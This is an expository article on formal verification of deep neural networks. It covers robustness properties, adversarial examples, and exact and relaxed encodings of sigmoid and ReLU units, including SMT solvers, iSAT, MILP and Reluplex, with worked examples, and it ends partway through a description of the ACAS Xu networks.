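# Formal verification of deep networks: the cost of exact sigmoid encodings, linear programming for ReLU units, and searches limited to extreme dimensions

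## What does it mean to prove a neural network safe around an input?

Formal verification of neural networks tries to prove mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tested. The region is usually small, such as all the images that differ from one photograph by a barely visible amount. Researchers made a few attempts in the early 2000s, mostly with aircraft software in mind. Interest revived in the following decade, after several groups showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an accurate classifier misclassify it. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) credits the revival to that discovery.

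Nobody can prove an image classifier correct outright, because there is no formula for what counts as a picture of a cat. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that this is why people use a learned network in the first place. Narrower properties can be written as formulas, and the one researchers have studied most is robustness, which means that small changes to the input should not change the answer.

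### The network and the property

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, plus a constant called the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation, written z. The unit then applies an activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

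Two activation functions matter here. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Verification is difficult only because of activation functions. Without them, a network of any depth would reduce to a single linear formula, and finding its largest output over a region would be easy.

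A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show most of what follows. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between -1 and 1, and

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 - x2
- y = act(z1) + act(z2)

where act is the ReLU, though the sigmoid can take its place with no other change. For the input (-0.5, 0.75), z1 is 0.25 and z2 is -1.25, so the first unit is on, the other is off, and y is 0.25. That record of which units are on and which are off is the activation pattern of the input. Both units are unstable, meaning that each can be on or off depending on where in the region the input lies.

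We can find the largest value of y by hand. A sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2, which here are 0, x1 + x2, x1 - x2 and 2·x1. None of these can exceed 2 while both inputs stay between -1 and 1, and the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so the true maximum is 2.

Suppose the network puts inputs with y above 2.5 in one class and all others in a second class. Let the reference input be (0, 0), and let distance be the largest change in any single coordinate. The square above then contains all inputs within distance epsilon = 1 of the reference. The network is robust on that square if it assigns every point in it to the same class as the reference. Any point it assigns to the other class is an adversarial example, and the robustness radius is the distance from the reference to the nearest adversarial example. The maximum of y within distance r is 2r, which reaches 2.5 at r =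 1.25, so the robustness radius here is 1.25.

Real classifiers have one output score per class, but the same form fits them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for one, adds a last layer that subtracts every other class's score from the score of the reference class, so that robustness comes down to the sign of a few numbers. The region need not surround a reference input either. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One of their properties, as Albarghouthi writes it out, covers every situation in which the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower: the score for taking no action must then stay below 1,500. (The system picks the action with the lowest score.)

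### Why testing falls short

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to run it on a set of test inputs and count the errors. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot explained why this cannot give a security guarantee. Finding n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, which is a lower bound on the failure rate. Someone who faces an attacker needs an upper bound, because the attacker can send inputs that the testers never tried. They also note that a model that withstands one method of generating adversarial examples may still fall to a method that uses more computation.

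Testing can miss adversarial examples. If the small network's class boundary were moved down from 2.5 to 1.9, adversarial examples would fill about 2.6% of the square, and ten inputs drawn at random would miss them all about 77% of the time. With only two inputs to the network, a few hundred more tests would almost certainly find one. But a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, has 784 inputs. Even the variants in which every pixel is at one end or the other of its allowed range number 2^784, or roughly 10^236, which is too many to test.

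Proof gives an upper bound on a network's failure rate under attack, though often a loose one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a report on the field's annual contest, lists several image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One of them correctly classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For 66.04% of the photographs, a verifier also proved that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2/255 (two steps on the 255-step scale) cannot produce a wrong class. Against an attacker limited to such changes, the classifier's failure rate on these photographs is therefore at least 16.46%, from testing, and at most 33.96%, from the proofs. The verifier ran for its full 1,000 seconds on 658 of the photographs without reaching an answer.

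Even the upper bound holds only for the photographs in the test set. Goodfellow and Papernot stress that each proof covers the neighbourhood of one chosen point, and that nobody can list in advance all the points where a classifier should be stable. Small balls are a convenient choice of neighbourhood because everyone agrees that all the images inside one should have the same class, but the region where the class should stay constant is presumably larger and much less regular.

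### From a network to a list of constraints

To check the small network by machine, write down everything that would have to be true of a counterexample:

- -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 (the input lies in the region)
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2 (the weights)
- a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2) (the ReLUs)
- y = a1 + a2 (the output)
- y > 2.5 (the property fails)

The last line negates the property. The property says that y is at most 2.5 for every input, so the last line requires y to be above 2.5. If no numbers satisfy all the lines together, the list is unsatisfiable, which means no counterexample exists and the property is proved. If some numbers do satisfy them, the values of x1 and x2 are an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network. The list has no solution with 2.5 in the last line, but it has many with 1.9, including one where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

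The list grows in proportion to the size of the network, since each unit adds a small, fixed number of lines, and software mostly writes it. Current tools share a query language, VNN-LIB, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) formally define in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. A query contains the lines about inputs and outputs, and each tool generates the lines in between from a separate network file. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that VNN-LIB supports only questions of the form "is there an input such that", so whoever writes the query must negate the "for every input" property by hand. If they negate it incorrectly, the tool can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

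Several kinds of solver, which accept different inputs, can work on such lists. A SAT solver accepts a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". An SMT solver accepts the same kind of formula with statements about numbers, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 2, in place of the variables. A linear program (LP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities that must all hold, together with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers.

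The list for the small network is almost an LP. One can drop its last line, maximize y and compare the result with 2.5. The two lines containing max do not fit, because "a1 equals z1 if z1 is positive and 0 otherwise" is an either/or condition, which an LP cannot express. An SMT solver accepts the condition as it stands, and a MILP solver accepts it once an extra variable, restricted to 0 or 1, records which case applies. LPs can be solved in polynomial time, but the problem with ReLUs is NP-complete.

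### Sound and complete

Interval arithmetic bounds y with much less computation, by computing a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities that feed into it. Both inputs lie in [-1, 1], so z1 and z2 each lie in [-2, 2], the two ReLU outputs each lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the proof fails, although the property is true. The bound becomes loose in the final addition, because a1 can reach 2 only when x2 is 1, and a2 only when x2 is -1. The separate ranges for a1 and a2 don't record that both depend on the same x2. On a square that extends to distance r, the interval bound is 4r, so this method can prove robustness only up to 0.625, half the true radius.

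Interval arithmetic is nevertheless sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved. Its ranges always contain the true values, so a range that stayed below 2.5 would prove the property. It is not complete, because a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time, and interval arithmetic can only return "unknown" here. Some authors define soundness more strictly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Under that definition, a tool that reported a violation merely because the interval bound came to 4 would not be sound.

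A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. PyRAT, a French verification tool, is complete for ReLU networks according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But every problem in the contest has a time limit, and a complete tool that runs out of time scores zero, as does an incomplete tool that gives up. The scoring gives far more weight to soundness. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, while a wrong one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues also describe benchmark problems that test verifiers for bugs, using planted counterexamples that ordinary attack methods rarely find. Any tool that reports such a problem as proved must contain an error.

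Even a bug-free verifier may not prove that the deployed network is safe. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers. Near a class boundary, this rounding can change the predicted class, so the soundness guarantee strictly applies only to the idealised network.

### Three ways to cut the cost

An exact solver will eventually prove that y never exceeds 2.5, but the same method may take too long on a network with thousands of units instead of two. Interval arithmetic takes almost no computation but fails to prove the bound. Between these extremes, researchers have tried three ways to reduce the computation the constraints require.

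Verifiers can relax the constraints by replacing each either/or condition with linear constraints that every real behaviour of the network still satisfies. Interval arithmetic is a crude relaxation of this kind. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, the property is proved. If they have one, it may not correspond to any actual input.

Verification methods can tighten the constraints, for example by fixing every ReLU in the state it has at the reference input, which leaves an ordinary linear program (LP). Any solution is an adversarial example, but if there is no solution, adversarial examples may still exist among the inputs that the added constraints exclude.

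A verifier can instead keep the network exact and search only part of the region, following some of the directions in which the input, or the activations in some layer, can move. Any adversarial example it finds is real, but if it finds none, there may still be one in the part it didn't search.

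## Why do exact encodings of sigmoid units fail to scale to deep networks?

With sigmoid units in place of ReLUs, the small network computes

y = 1/(1 + e^(-x1 - x2)) + 1/(1 + e^(-x1 + x2))

and one can still find its largest value by hand. Both terms grow with x1, so x1 must be 1. If x2 is 0, both pre-activations then equal 1. Moving x2 away from 0 raises one pre-activation and lowers the other by the same amount. The sigmoid gets flatter as its input rises above 0, so one unit gains less than the other loses, and x2 = 0 is the best choice. The maximum is 2/(1 + e^(-1)), about 1.462.

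In the ReLU version, the corner (1, 1) gives the maximum of 2. Here that corner gives only 1.381, and the maximum lies in the middle of an edge.

Solvers split a ReLU network into finitely many linear cases, one for each activation pattern. The small network has four. In each case, an LP solver finds the largest y at a corner of the region where that case applies. If all the weights are rational, this maximum is rational too. But 2/(1 + e^(-1)) is irrational, and it is not even the root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, because e is not. So no finite set of linear cases with rational weights can produce it.

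An exact encoding therefore has to keep the exponential. The line for the first unit becomes a1 · (1 + e^(-z1)) = 1, which multiplies one unknown by the exponential of another. Linear arithmetic allows neither exponentials of unknowns nor products of them.

The rest of this section uses y = 1.5 as the class boundary. The sigmoid network is then robust on the whole square, with a margin of 0.038.

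### Can any algorithm settle the question?

A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in it correctly in finite time. In the 1940s the logician Alfred Tarski found such an algorithm for statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and comparison. Tarski's exponential function problem, open since the 1950s, is whether such an algorithm exists when the statements may also contain the exponential function. The class becomes undecidable if the statements may also contain the sine function and the constants π and log 2.

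*Verisig* (2018), a paper on systems controlled by sigmoid networks, showed that verifying networks with one hidden layer is decidable. The small network suggests why. If u = e^(-x1) and v = e^(-x2), the two sigmoids become 1/(1 + uv) and v/(u + v), and the square becomes the condition that u and v lie between 1/e and e. Multiplying out the denominators leaves only polynomials, which Tarski's method can handle. The constant e doesn't prevent this, because it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so computing enough digits of such a polynomial's value at e always reveals its sign.

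This trick fails with a second hidden layer, because a unit there computes e raised to a power that already contains 1/(1 + uv), and no substitution removes both levels of exponential. *Verisig* also showed that deeper networks remain decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this unproved conjecture from number theory holds that exponentials obey no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. The fact about e is a small, proved part of it. The conjecture helps because computing more digits can show that two expressions differ but can never prove that they are equal.

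*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links network verification to Tarski's problem in both directions. In the easy direction, an algorithm for real arithmetic with exponentials would also settle verification queries about sigmoid networks, because each line a = sigmoid(z) can be rewritten as (e^z + 1) · a = e^z.

The converse takes more work, because a network only ever multiplies by fixed weights, while Tarski's statements can multiply two unknowns. Logarithms get round this, since ln(a · b) = ln a + ln b turns a product into a sum. So the proof has to build the logarithm out of activation functions, and for this it uses three of them:

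- the sigmoid
- tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from -1 to 1
- NLReLU, a rarely used function equal to ln(max(0, x) + 1)

For x of at least 1, ln x is NLReLU(x - 1). For x between 0 and 1, writing out the inverses shows that it equals sigmoid⁻¹(x) - 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x). A verification query is only about whether some input exists, while Tarski's statements can mix "for every" with "there is". Isac and colleagues handle this difference with an older theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, by which it is enough to treat the function e^(1/(1+x²)), for which every statement has an equivalent "there is" form.

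Verification of networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is decidable exactly if real arithmetic with exponentials is. For networks with sigmoids alone, the proof shows only that verification is decidable if the arithmetic is. If the arithmetic turned out to be undecidable, which is the open question in Tarski's problem, a complete verifier for pure sigmoid networks might still exist. Isac and colleagues hope to remove NLReLU from the proof. As of 2023, they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on networks with smooth activation functions.

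The situation is different if a small error is acceptable. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether a network's output can reach 0 somewhere in a region is NP-complete for sigmoids as well as ReLUs if -epsilon counts as close enough. Isac and colleagues proved that any verification query whose property combines linear inequalities on the outputs can be reduced to this problem by adding a few extra units. To test whether p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 both hold, for example, they add a final output -ReLU(-p) - ReLU(-q), which reaches 0 only if neither p nor q is negative. The tolerance then applies only to that output, and they leave open how it relates to the more natural idea of allowing a small error in every unit.

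Sigmoid verification with a tolerance is in the same complexity class as exact ReLU verification. Tarski's open problem limits what anyone can guarantee about an exact answer, but it cannot explain why a solver runs for hours on a network with a few hundred units. The long runtime has to do with how solvers search.

### Narrowing and splitting

Solvers that accept exponentials keep a range for every quantity, rather than calculating an expression such as 2/(1 + e^(-1)), and shrink the ranges until one is empty or all are tiny. The SMT solver iSAT uses this technique, called interval constraint propagation. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) describes how iSAT alternates between deduction steps, which use each constraint to remove values that cannot be part of any solution, and decision steps, which split one variable's range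 and continue in one of the parts. If a range becomes empty, iSAT goes back and tries an unexplored part. Once no part remains, the formula has no solution and the property is proved.

Interval arithmetic, as the previous section used it, only runs forwards from inputs to outputs. On the sigmoid network it puts both units between 0.119 and 0.881 and y at no more than 1.762, which is too high to prove that y cannot exceed 1.5. Constraint propagation also runs backwards from the requirement that y exceed 1.5. If one unit can contribute at most 0.881, the other must contribute at least 0.619. Because the sigmoid always rises, the solver can invert it to get a pre-activation of at least 0.486. Both x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 must then be at least 0.486, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie within 0.514 of 0. This narrower range for x2 lowers the largest possible pre-activation, so the next round starts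 from tighter bounds.

| Round | Most one unit can output | Least the other must output | x2 must lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.619 | 0.514 of 0 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.245 of 0 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.724 | 0.037 of 0 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.762 | (contradiction) |

In the fourth round each unit would have to output more than it can, so no counterexample exists. The solver has proved the property without splitting any range. Computers store only finitely many digits, so iSAT rounds the ends of each range outwards to the nearest number it can represent. This loses no real solutions, so the proof stays sound.

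When the boundary is close to the true maximum, the solver may not be able to settle whether the property holds. Suppose the boundary is 1.4625, which is 0.0004 above the maximum, and the solver stops once its ranges satisfy the constraints to within a tolerance of 0.001, usually written delta. It may then stop at a tiny box around (1, 0) and report that a solution exists up to delta. It would report the same for a boundary of 1.4620, where (1, 0) really is a counterexample. An answer of "no solution" proves the exact property, but "solution up to delta" only means that the constraints have a solution when each is loosened slightly. iSAT reports what Grundt and colleagues call a candidate solution, a range for each variable in which a solution might lie, and somebody has to examine it afterwards.

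### Why the work grows with units and layers

Propagation did well on the small network because only one other unit could make up for each unit's shortfall. Two copies of that network side by side have four separate inputs and four hidden units, and the sum of the four outputs has a true maximum of 2.924. Suppose the solver has to check whether the sum can exceed 3. The other three units can supply up to 2.642, so any single unit needs to contribute only 0.358, which corresponds to a pre-activation of at least -0.586. Every value of x1 and x2 between -1 and 1 is compatible with that, so propagation doesn't narrow the input ranges at all and the solver has to split.

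A solver that only splits and then bounds forwards shows how quickly the work grows. For one copy, cutting the range of x2 into slices 1/4 wide is not enough, because in the slice from 0 to 1/4 the two units can reach 0.777 and 0.731, which add up to more than 1.5. Cutting it into 16 slices 1/8 wide is enough. With two copies the solver has to combine every slice of one with every slice of the other, making 256 boxes, and with ten copies about 1.1 trillion. A careful user would bound each copy separately, because the copies share no inputs. This isn't possible in a trained network, where nearly every unit depends on the same inputs. Real solvers do much better than this uniform grid, since they split unevenly and propagate after each split. But even with a tolerance the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

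Depth adds a second source of slack. Suppose a unit in the next layer has pre-activation a1 - a2. The separate ranges for a1 and a2 allow this difference to be anywhere from -0.762 to 0.762, but it always stays between -0.462 and 0.462. Like the interval bound on the ReLU network, the separate ranges do not account for a1 and a2 depending on the same inputs. Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them again.

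The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so it shrinks the range of a unit's pre-activation by a factor of at least 4. If the unit sums n inputs with weights of size w, that pre-activation range can be n·w times as wide as the range of each input. As a rough rule, ranges therefore grow from one layer to the next when n·w is more than 4 and the units operate near the steep middle of the curve. With layers of 50 units and weights of size 0.5, n·w/4 is 6.25, so a pre-activation range only 0.02 wide in the first layer becomes 0.125 wide in the second, 0.78 in the third and about 4.8 in the fourth. If this last range is centred on 0, the fourth layer's outputs can lie anywhere between 0.08 and 0.92, a range too wide to be of much use. The solver can recover the precision only by splitting ranges earlier in the network, and each split replaces one problem with two.

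### The first tools replaced the sigmoid with boxes

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built the first automated verifier for such networks in 2010. It covered the sigmoid curve with a row of fixed-width boxes instead of encoding it exactly. Within each box, the output could take any value between the curve's lowest and highest points there. Each box is a linear condition, so the solver HySAT, a predecessor of iSAT, could search the resulting formula. The boxes contain the real curve, so a proof about this relaxed network also holds for the real one.

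If the small network's boxes are 0.5 wide, a pre-activation of 1 falls in the box from 1 to 1.5, where the output may be anything from 0.731 to 0.818. Two such outputs can add up to 1.635, so the solver reports the input (1, 0) as a violation of the 1.5 boundary. The real network outputs 1.462 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool then narrows the boxes and tries again. The loosened network can still reach 1.555 at a width of 0.25 and 1.510 at 0.125, but only 1.486 at 0.0625, where the proof succeeds. At that width each unit has 64 boxes between -2 and 2, so two units have 4,096 combinations.

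A blog post on the 2010 paper, decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, points out that a spurious counterexample triggers the refinement but does not guide it. A single parameter sets how much narrower the boxes become, and refinement takes a long time when its value is small. Pulina and Tacchella also added the spurious counterexamples, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrained the network, which brought its outputs closer to the safe range.

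Their case study was an industrial robot arm with six joints. A network took the six joint angles and predicted the position of the device at the end of the arm, and the property to verify was that the prediction always stays within set bounds. The network had three hidden units and was trained on 141 examples. A post on decomposition.al raises two fair objections to this test. Clipping the output would keep it within bounds without any proof, and the position of the arm's end follows from the joint angles by ordinary geometry, so the task did not need a learned network. The post also notes that training seems to have taken 0.64 seconds. The repair loop retrains the network repeatedly, which would be impractical for a network that takes days to train.

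Pulina and Tacchella next tested whether other solvers would cope better. They published a first comparison of general-purpose SMT solvers in 2011 and extended it in 2012. The 2011 formulas used the loosened encoding, which contained only combinations of linear constraints and none of the exponentials that make sigmoids theoretically difficult, but they were still hard for the solvers of the day to solve. In a survey, Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, put the number of activation functions in this early work in the order of tens. They saw essentially the same limits in a 2015 study by Scheibler and colleagues, who used SMT over nonlinear arithmetic to check a network that controls an inverted pendulum.

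Later papers quote different network sizes for this work, mostly because they describe different papers or count differently. The figure of three hidden neurons comes from the 2010 robot arm. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) gives six nodes for the same paper, perhaps because it also counts nodes outside the hidden layer. Descriptions of fewer than a dozen neurons fit either number. The figure of 20 hidden neurons refers to the 2012 solver comparison and to formulas that encode the whole network at once.

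### Rewriting the sigmoid

Two other projects removed the exponential without covering the curve in boxes. *Verisig* uses the fact that the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. If a quantity g starts at 1/2 and changes at the rate z · g · (1 - g), it equals sigmoid(z) after one unit of time. For z = 1, that is about 0.731. The equation contains only products, so the network can be rewritten as a system that evolves over time, and existing tools can enclose everything such a system might do. The paper used a tool called Flow* and tested the combination on one controller from reinforcement learning and another that imitated a conventional controller with safety guarantees. The rewriting is exact but the enclosure is approximate, so the difficulty becomes computing the enclosure accurately. The paper suggests that a solver specialised for the sigmoid could improve both speed and precision.

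The other project dealt with the program that runs on the device. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) replaces the sigmoid with a table of 4,000 stored values, which covers inputs from -20 to 20 in steps of 0.01. The function returns 0 below that range and 1 above it. If the deployed program uses the same table, the encoding is exact for that program, and Tarski's problem does not arise because only finitely many values are possible. But each unit then has thousands of cases, and two units have 16 million combinations. To reduce the search, the method adds facts for the solver to assume, such as that every stored value lies between 0 and 1, and uses interval analysis to limit which part of the table each unit can reach.

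### Keeping the exponential

Grundt and colleagues compared an exact treatment of the sigmoid with the boxes on the same solver, iSAT, using three encodings. The compositional encoding writes the function out with iSAT's built-in multiplication and exponential. The dedicated encoding adds a new rule to iSAT that narrows ranges across the whole sigmoid in one step. The approximating encoding uses boxes 0.5 wide between -8 and 8, much like those of 2010.

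Their main test was a simplified train control system, in which a network receives the speed of a train and the positions of that train and the one ahead, and advises whether to brake in an emergency. They trained 16 networks for it, with between 24 and 500 hidden units in two to five layers, and checked each one in four scenarios with a limit of four hours per run.

| Encoding | Runs finished, of 64 | Total run time |
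|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.87 days |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.74 days |
| Approximating | 26 | 7.14 days |

The boxes were the slowest option, even though they discard information to make the problem easier. They took about ten times as long as the dedicated rule on many runs, though they were much faster on a few. Grundt and colleagues suspect the cause is the long list of either/or conditions, which gives the solver 34 cases to choose between for each unit, but they did not test this. The result is evidence against assuming that a cruder sigmoid is always faster to solve. Linear bounds, covered in a later section, avoid the problem by giving each unit a pair of lines instead of a list of cases.

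A harder task was to prove that the network always advises braking when the gap between the trains is below the 400-metre safety margin and the rear train is travelling at between 20 and 80 metres per second. The dedicated rule finished on 8 of the 16 networks and proved 6 of them safe, the largest with 200 hidden units. The compositional encoding proved two safe, with 24 and 60 hidden units. Size alone did not determine the outcome, because the dedicated rule succeeded on two networks of 200 units and failed on some much smaller ones.

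The two exact encodings performed almost equally on handwritten digits. Grundt and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST, with 588 and 1,176 hidden units, and allowed each pixel to change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each network, they ran nine queries on each of 20 images, one for each wrong digit. The dedicated rule proved 119 of the 360 queries and ran out of time on the other 241, while the compositional encoding proved 118. An image counts as robust only if all nine of its queries are proved, so proving a third of the queries does not mean proving a third of the images robust.

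Part of the difficulty came from long sums rather than from sigmoids. Grundt and colleagues gave iSAT the simple problem of finding numbers between 0 and 1 whose average equals another number between 0 and 1. Its solving time grew exponentially with the number of terms. Reorganising how iSAT stores long sums helped considerably, but the growth remained exponential, and the solver ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory beyond 4,096 terms. Every unit in the first layer of an MNIST network sums 784 pixels. iSAT was built for small formulas with complicated functions, so it is poorly suited to networks, which consist mostly of very long sums.

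iSAT is a specialised tool, so its results leave open how mainstream solvers would do. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested four of them on networks that predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from its other sensor readings. The networks had one or two hidden layers with 16 to 64 units in total, and came in ReLU, sigmoid and tanh versions. For each version they posed 30 queries, which varied how far the inputs could move (0.001, 0.01 or 0.1) and how far an output had to move to count as a failure (0.1 or 1). Each solver had one hour per query. They used default settings and wrote the sigmoid directly as 1/(1 + e^(-x)), with no encoding tricks, because they wanted to know what an ordinary user would get.

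Only two of the solvers, MathSAT and cvc5, accept exponentials. MathSAT solved 7 of the 30 sigmoid queries, and cvc5 solved none. Neither solved any tanh queries. The 7 that MathSAT solved were the easy ones, because an output had to move by at least 1 to count as a failure, and Guidotti and colleagues had scaled the data to lie between 0 and 1 or between -1 and 1. MathSAT solved no query with the stricter limit of 0.1, even on a layer of 16 units whose inputs could move by only 0.001.

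The ReLU versions of the same networks show how much of this is due to the activation function. The table gives MathSAT's time in seconds when inputs could move by 0.001 and an output had to move by 1.

| Hidden units | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.035 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 0.045 | 1,475 |
| 16 and 8 | 0.055 | 209 |
| 64 | 0.072 | over 3,600 |
| 32 and 16 | 0.177 | over 3,600 |

Doubling a single sigmoid layer from 16 to 32 units multiplied the solving time by more than 600, while the ReLU time barely changed. Guidotti and colleagues trained each version separately, so the weights differ, but that is unlikely to explain differences in time this large. MathSAT and cvc5 each solved 29 of the 30 ReLU queries, and Z3 and Yices2, which do not accept exponentials, each solved 26. Some ReLU queries were still slow. With 64 units and inputs free to move by 0.1, MathSAT needed 2,891 seconds. No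 solver finished the query with the same input range and an output limit of 1 on the network with layers of 32 and 16 units.

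## What does exactness cost when the units are ReLUs?

A ReLU with pre-activation z and output a is either on, with z ≥ 0 and a = z, or off, with z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Once a solver fixes the case for every unit, the remaining problem is a linear program (LP).

In the small network, the diagonals of the square, where z1 or z2 is 0, separate the four activation patterns into triangles.

| Triangle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | y inside it | Largest y |
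|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | 2·x1 | 2, for example at (1, 0) |
| Top | on | off | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| Bottom | off | on | x1 - x2 | 2, at (1, -1) |
| Left | off | off | 0 | 0 |

None of the four LPs reaches 2.5, so together they prove the property.

With n unstable units there can be up to 2^n patterns, though some may be impossible. For instance, three units with the same two inputs produce at most seven patterns, because three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. For 300 unstable units the bound is about 2 × 10^90, and no computer can solve that many LPs one by one. Exact verifiers for ReLU networks therefore try to settle many patterns at once.

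### Turning the choice into a variable

For each unstable unit, the MILP encoding needs the extra 0-or-1 variable, here called d, as well as a number l that z never goes below and a number u that z never goes above. Four inequalities then replace the line with max:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·d
- a ≤ z - l·(1 - d)

In the small network l = -2 and u = 2 for both units, so the last two lines become a ≤ 2·d and a ≤ z + 2·(1 - d). If d = 1, the last line becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z forces a = z, and a ≥ 0 keeps z from being negative. If d = 0, the third line becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 forces a = 0, and a ≥ z keeps z from being positive. The remaining line in each case, a ≤ 2 or a ≤ z + 2, excludes nothing because z always lies between -2 and 2. The encoding is therefore exact.

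The solver rarely needs to try every combination of values for d. It first solves an LP in which each d can be any number between 0 and 1 (the triangle relaxation, which a later section covers). It fixes a unit's d only if that LP doesn't answer the question. If the LP bounds y below 2.5 after the solver fixes a few units, the solver can discard every pattern that agrees with those choices.

The encoding stays correct if l and u are much too wide, but the LP then constrains the output very little. With l = -1,000 and u = 1,000, for example, the inequalities allow an output of 499 at z = -2 and d = 0.499, although the real output is 0. With l = -2 and u = 2, the only output they allow at z = -2 is 0.

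### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues avoided most of the splitting by modifying the simplex method, a classic LP algorithm. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and corrects one out-of-range variable at a time, adjusting others so that the equations always hold. Their version, Reluplex, treats each ReLU as a pair, the pre-activation z and the output a, and temporarily allows a to differ from max(0, z).

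Take the small network with the class boundary at 1.9, where a counterexample exists. One possible run goes as follows.

1. Every variable starts at 0. The equations and both ReLUs hold, but y is too small. Reluplex raises y to 1.9 and, because y = a1 + a2, raises a1 to 1.9 as well.
2. The first ReLU is now broken, since a1 is 1.9 and z1 is 0. Reluplex raises z1 to 1.9, which pushes x1 to 1.9, past its limit of 1.
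3. It lowers x1 to 1 and makes up the difference with x2, which becomes 0.9. This changes z2 to 0.1.
4. The second ReLU is now broken, since z2 is 0.1 and a2 is 0. Reluplex sets a2 to 0.1 and lets y rise to 2.

Every constraint now holds, so (1, 0.9) is an adversarial example. Reluplex found it without first fixing either unit as on or off.

If Reluplex had kept y at 1.9 in step 4, raising a2 to 0.1 would have pushed a1 down to 1.8 and broken the first ReLU again. Lowering z1 to 1.8 would then have raised z2 to 0.2 and broken the second. Each repair would have undone the previous one and shifted the values by 0.1. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on the unit after five, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One branch assumes z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0. Because a network has finitely many units to split, the search always ends.

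Reluplex also tightens bounds while proving a property. With the boundary back at 2.5, a counterexample needs y to be at least 2.5. Neither unit can output more than 2, so each must output at least 0.5, which means both are on. Then y = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2. This proves the property without any splits. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest.

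Reluplex also looks for the cause of each contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once.

Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact fractions would make each simplex step at least ten times slower, and a large query can need millions of steps. Reluplex checks the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. So although the algorithm is sound and complete in theory, a proof from this program is slightly weaker than a mathematical proof.

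### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks, which together replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning no action, and a weak or strong turn left or right.

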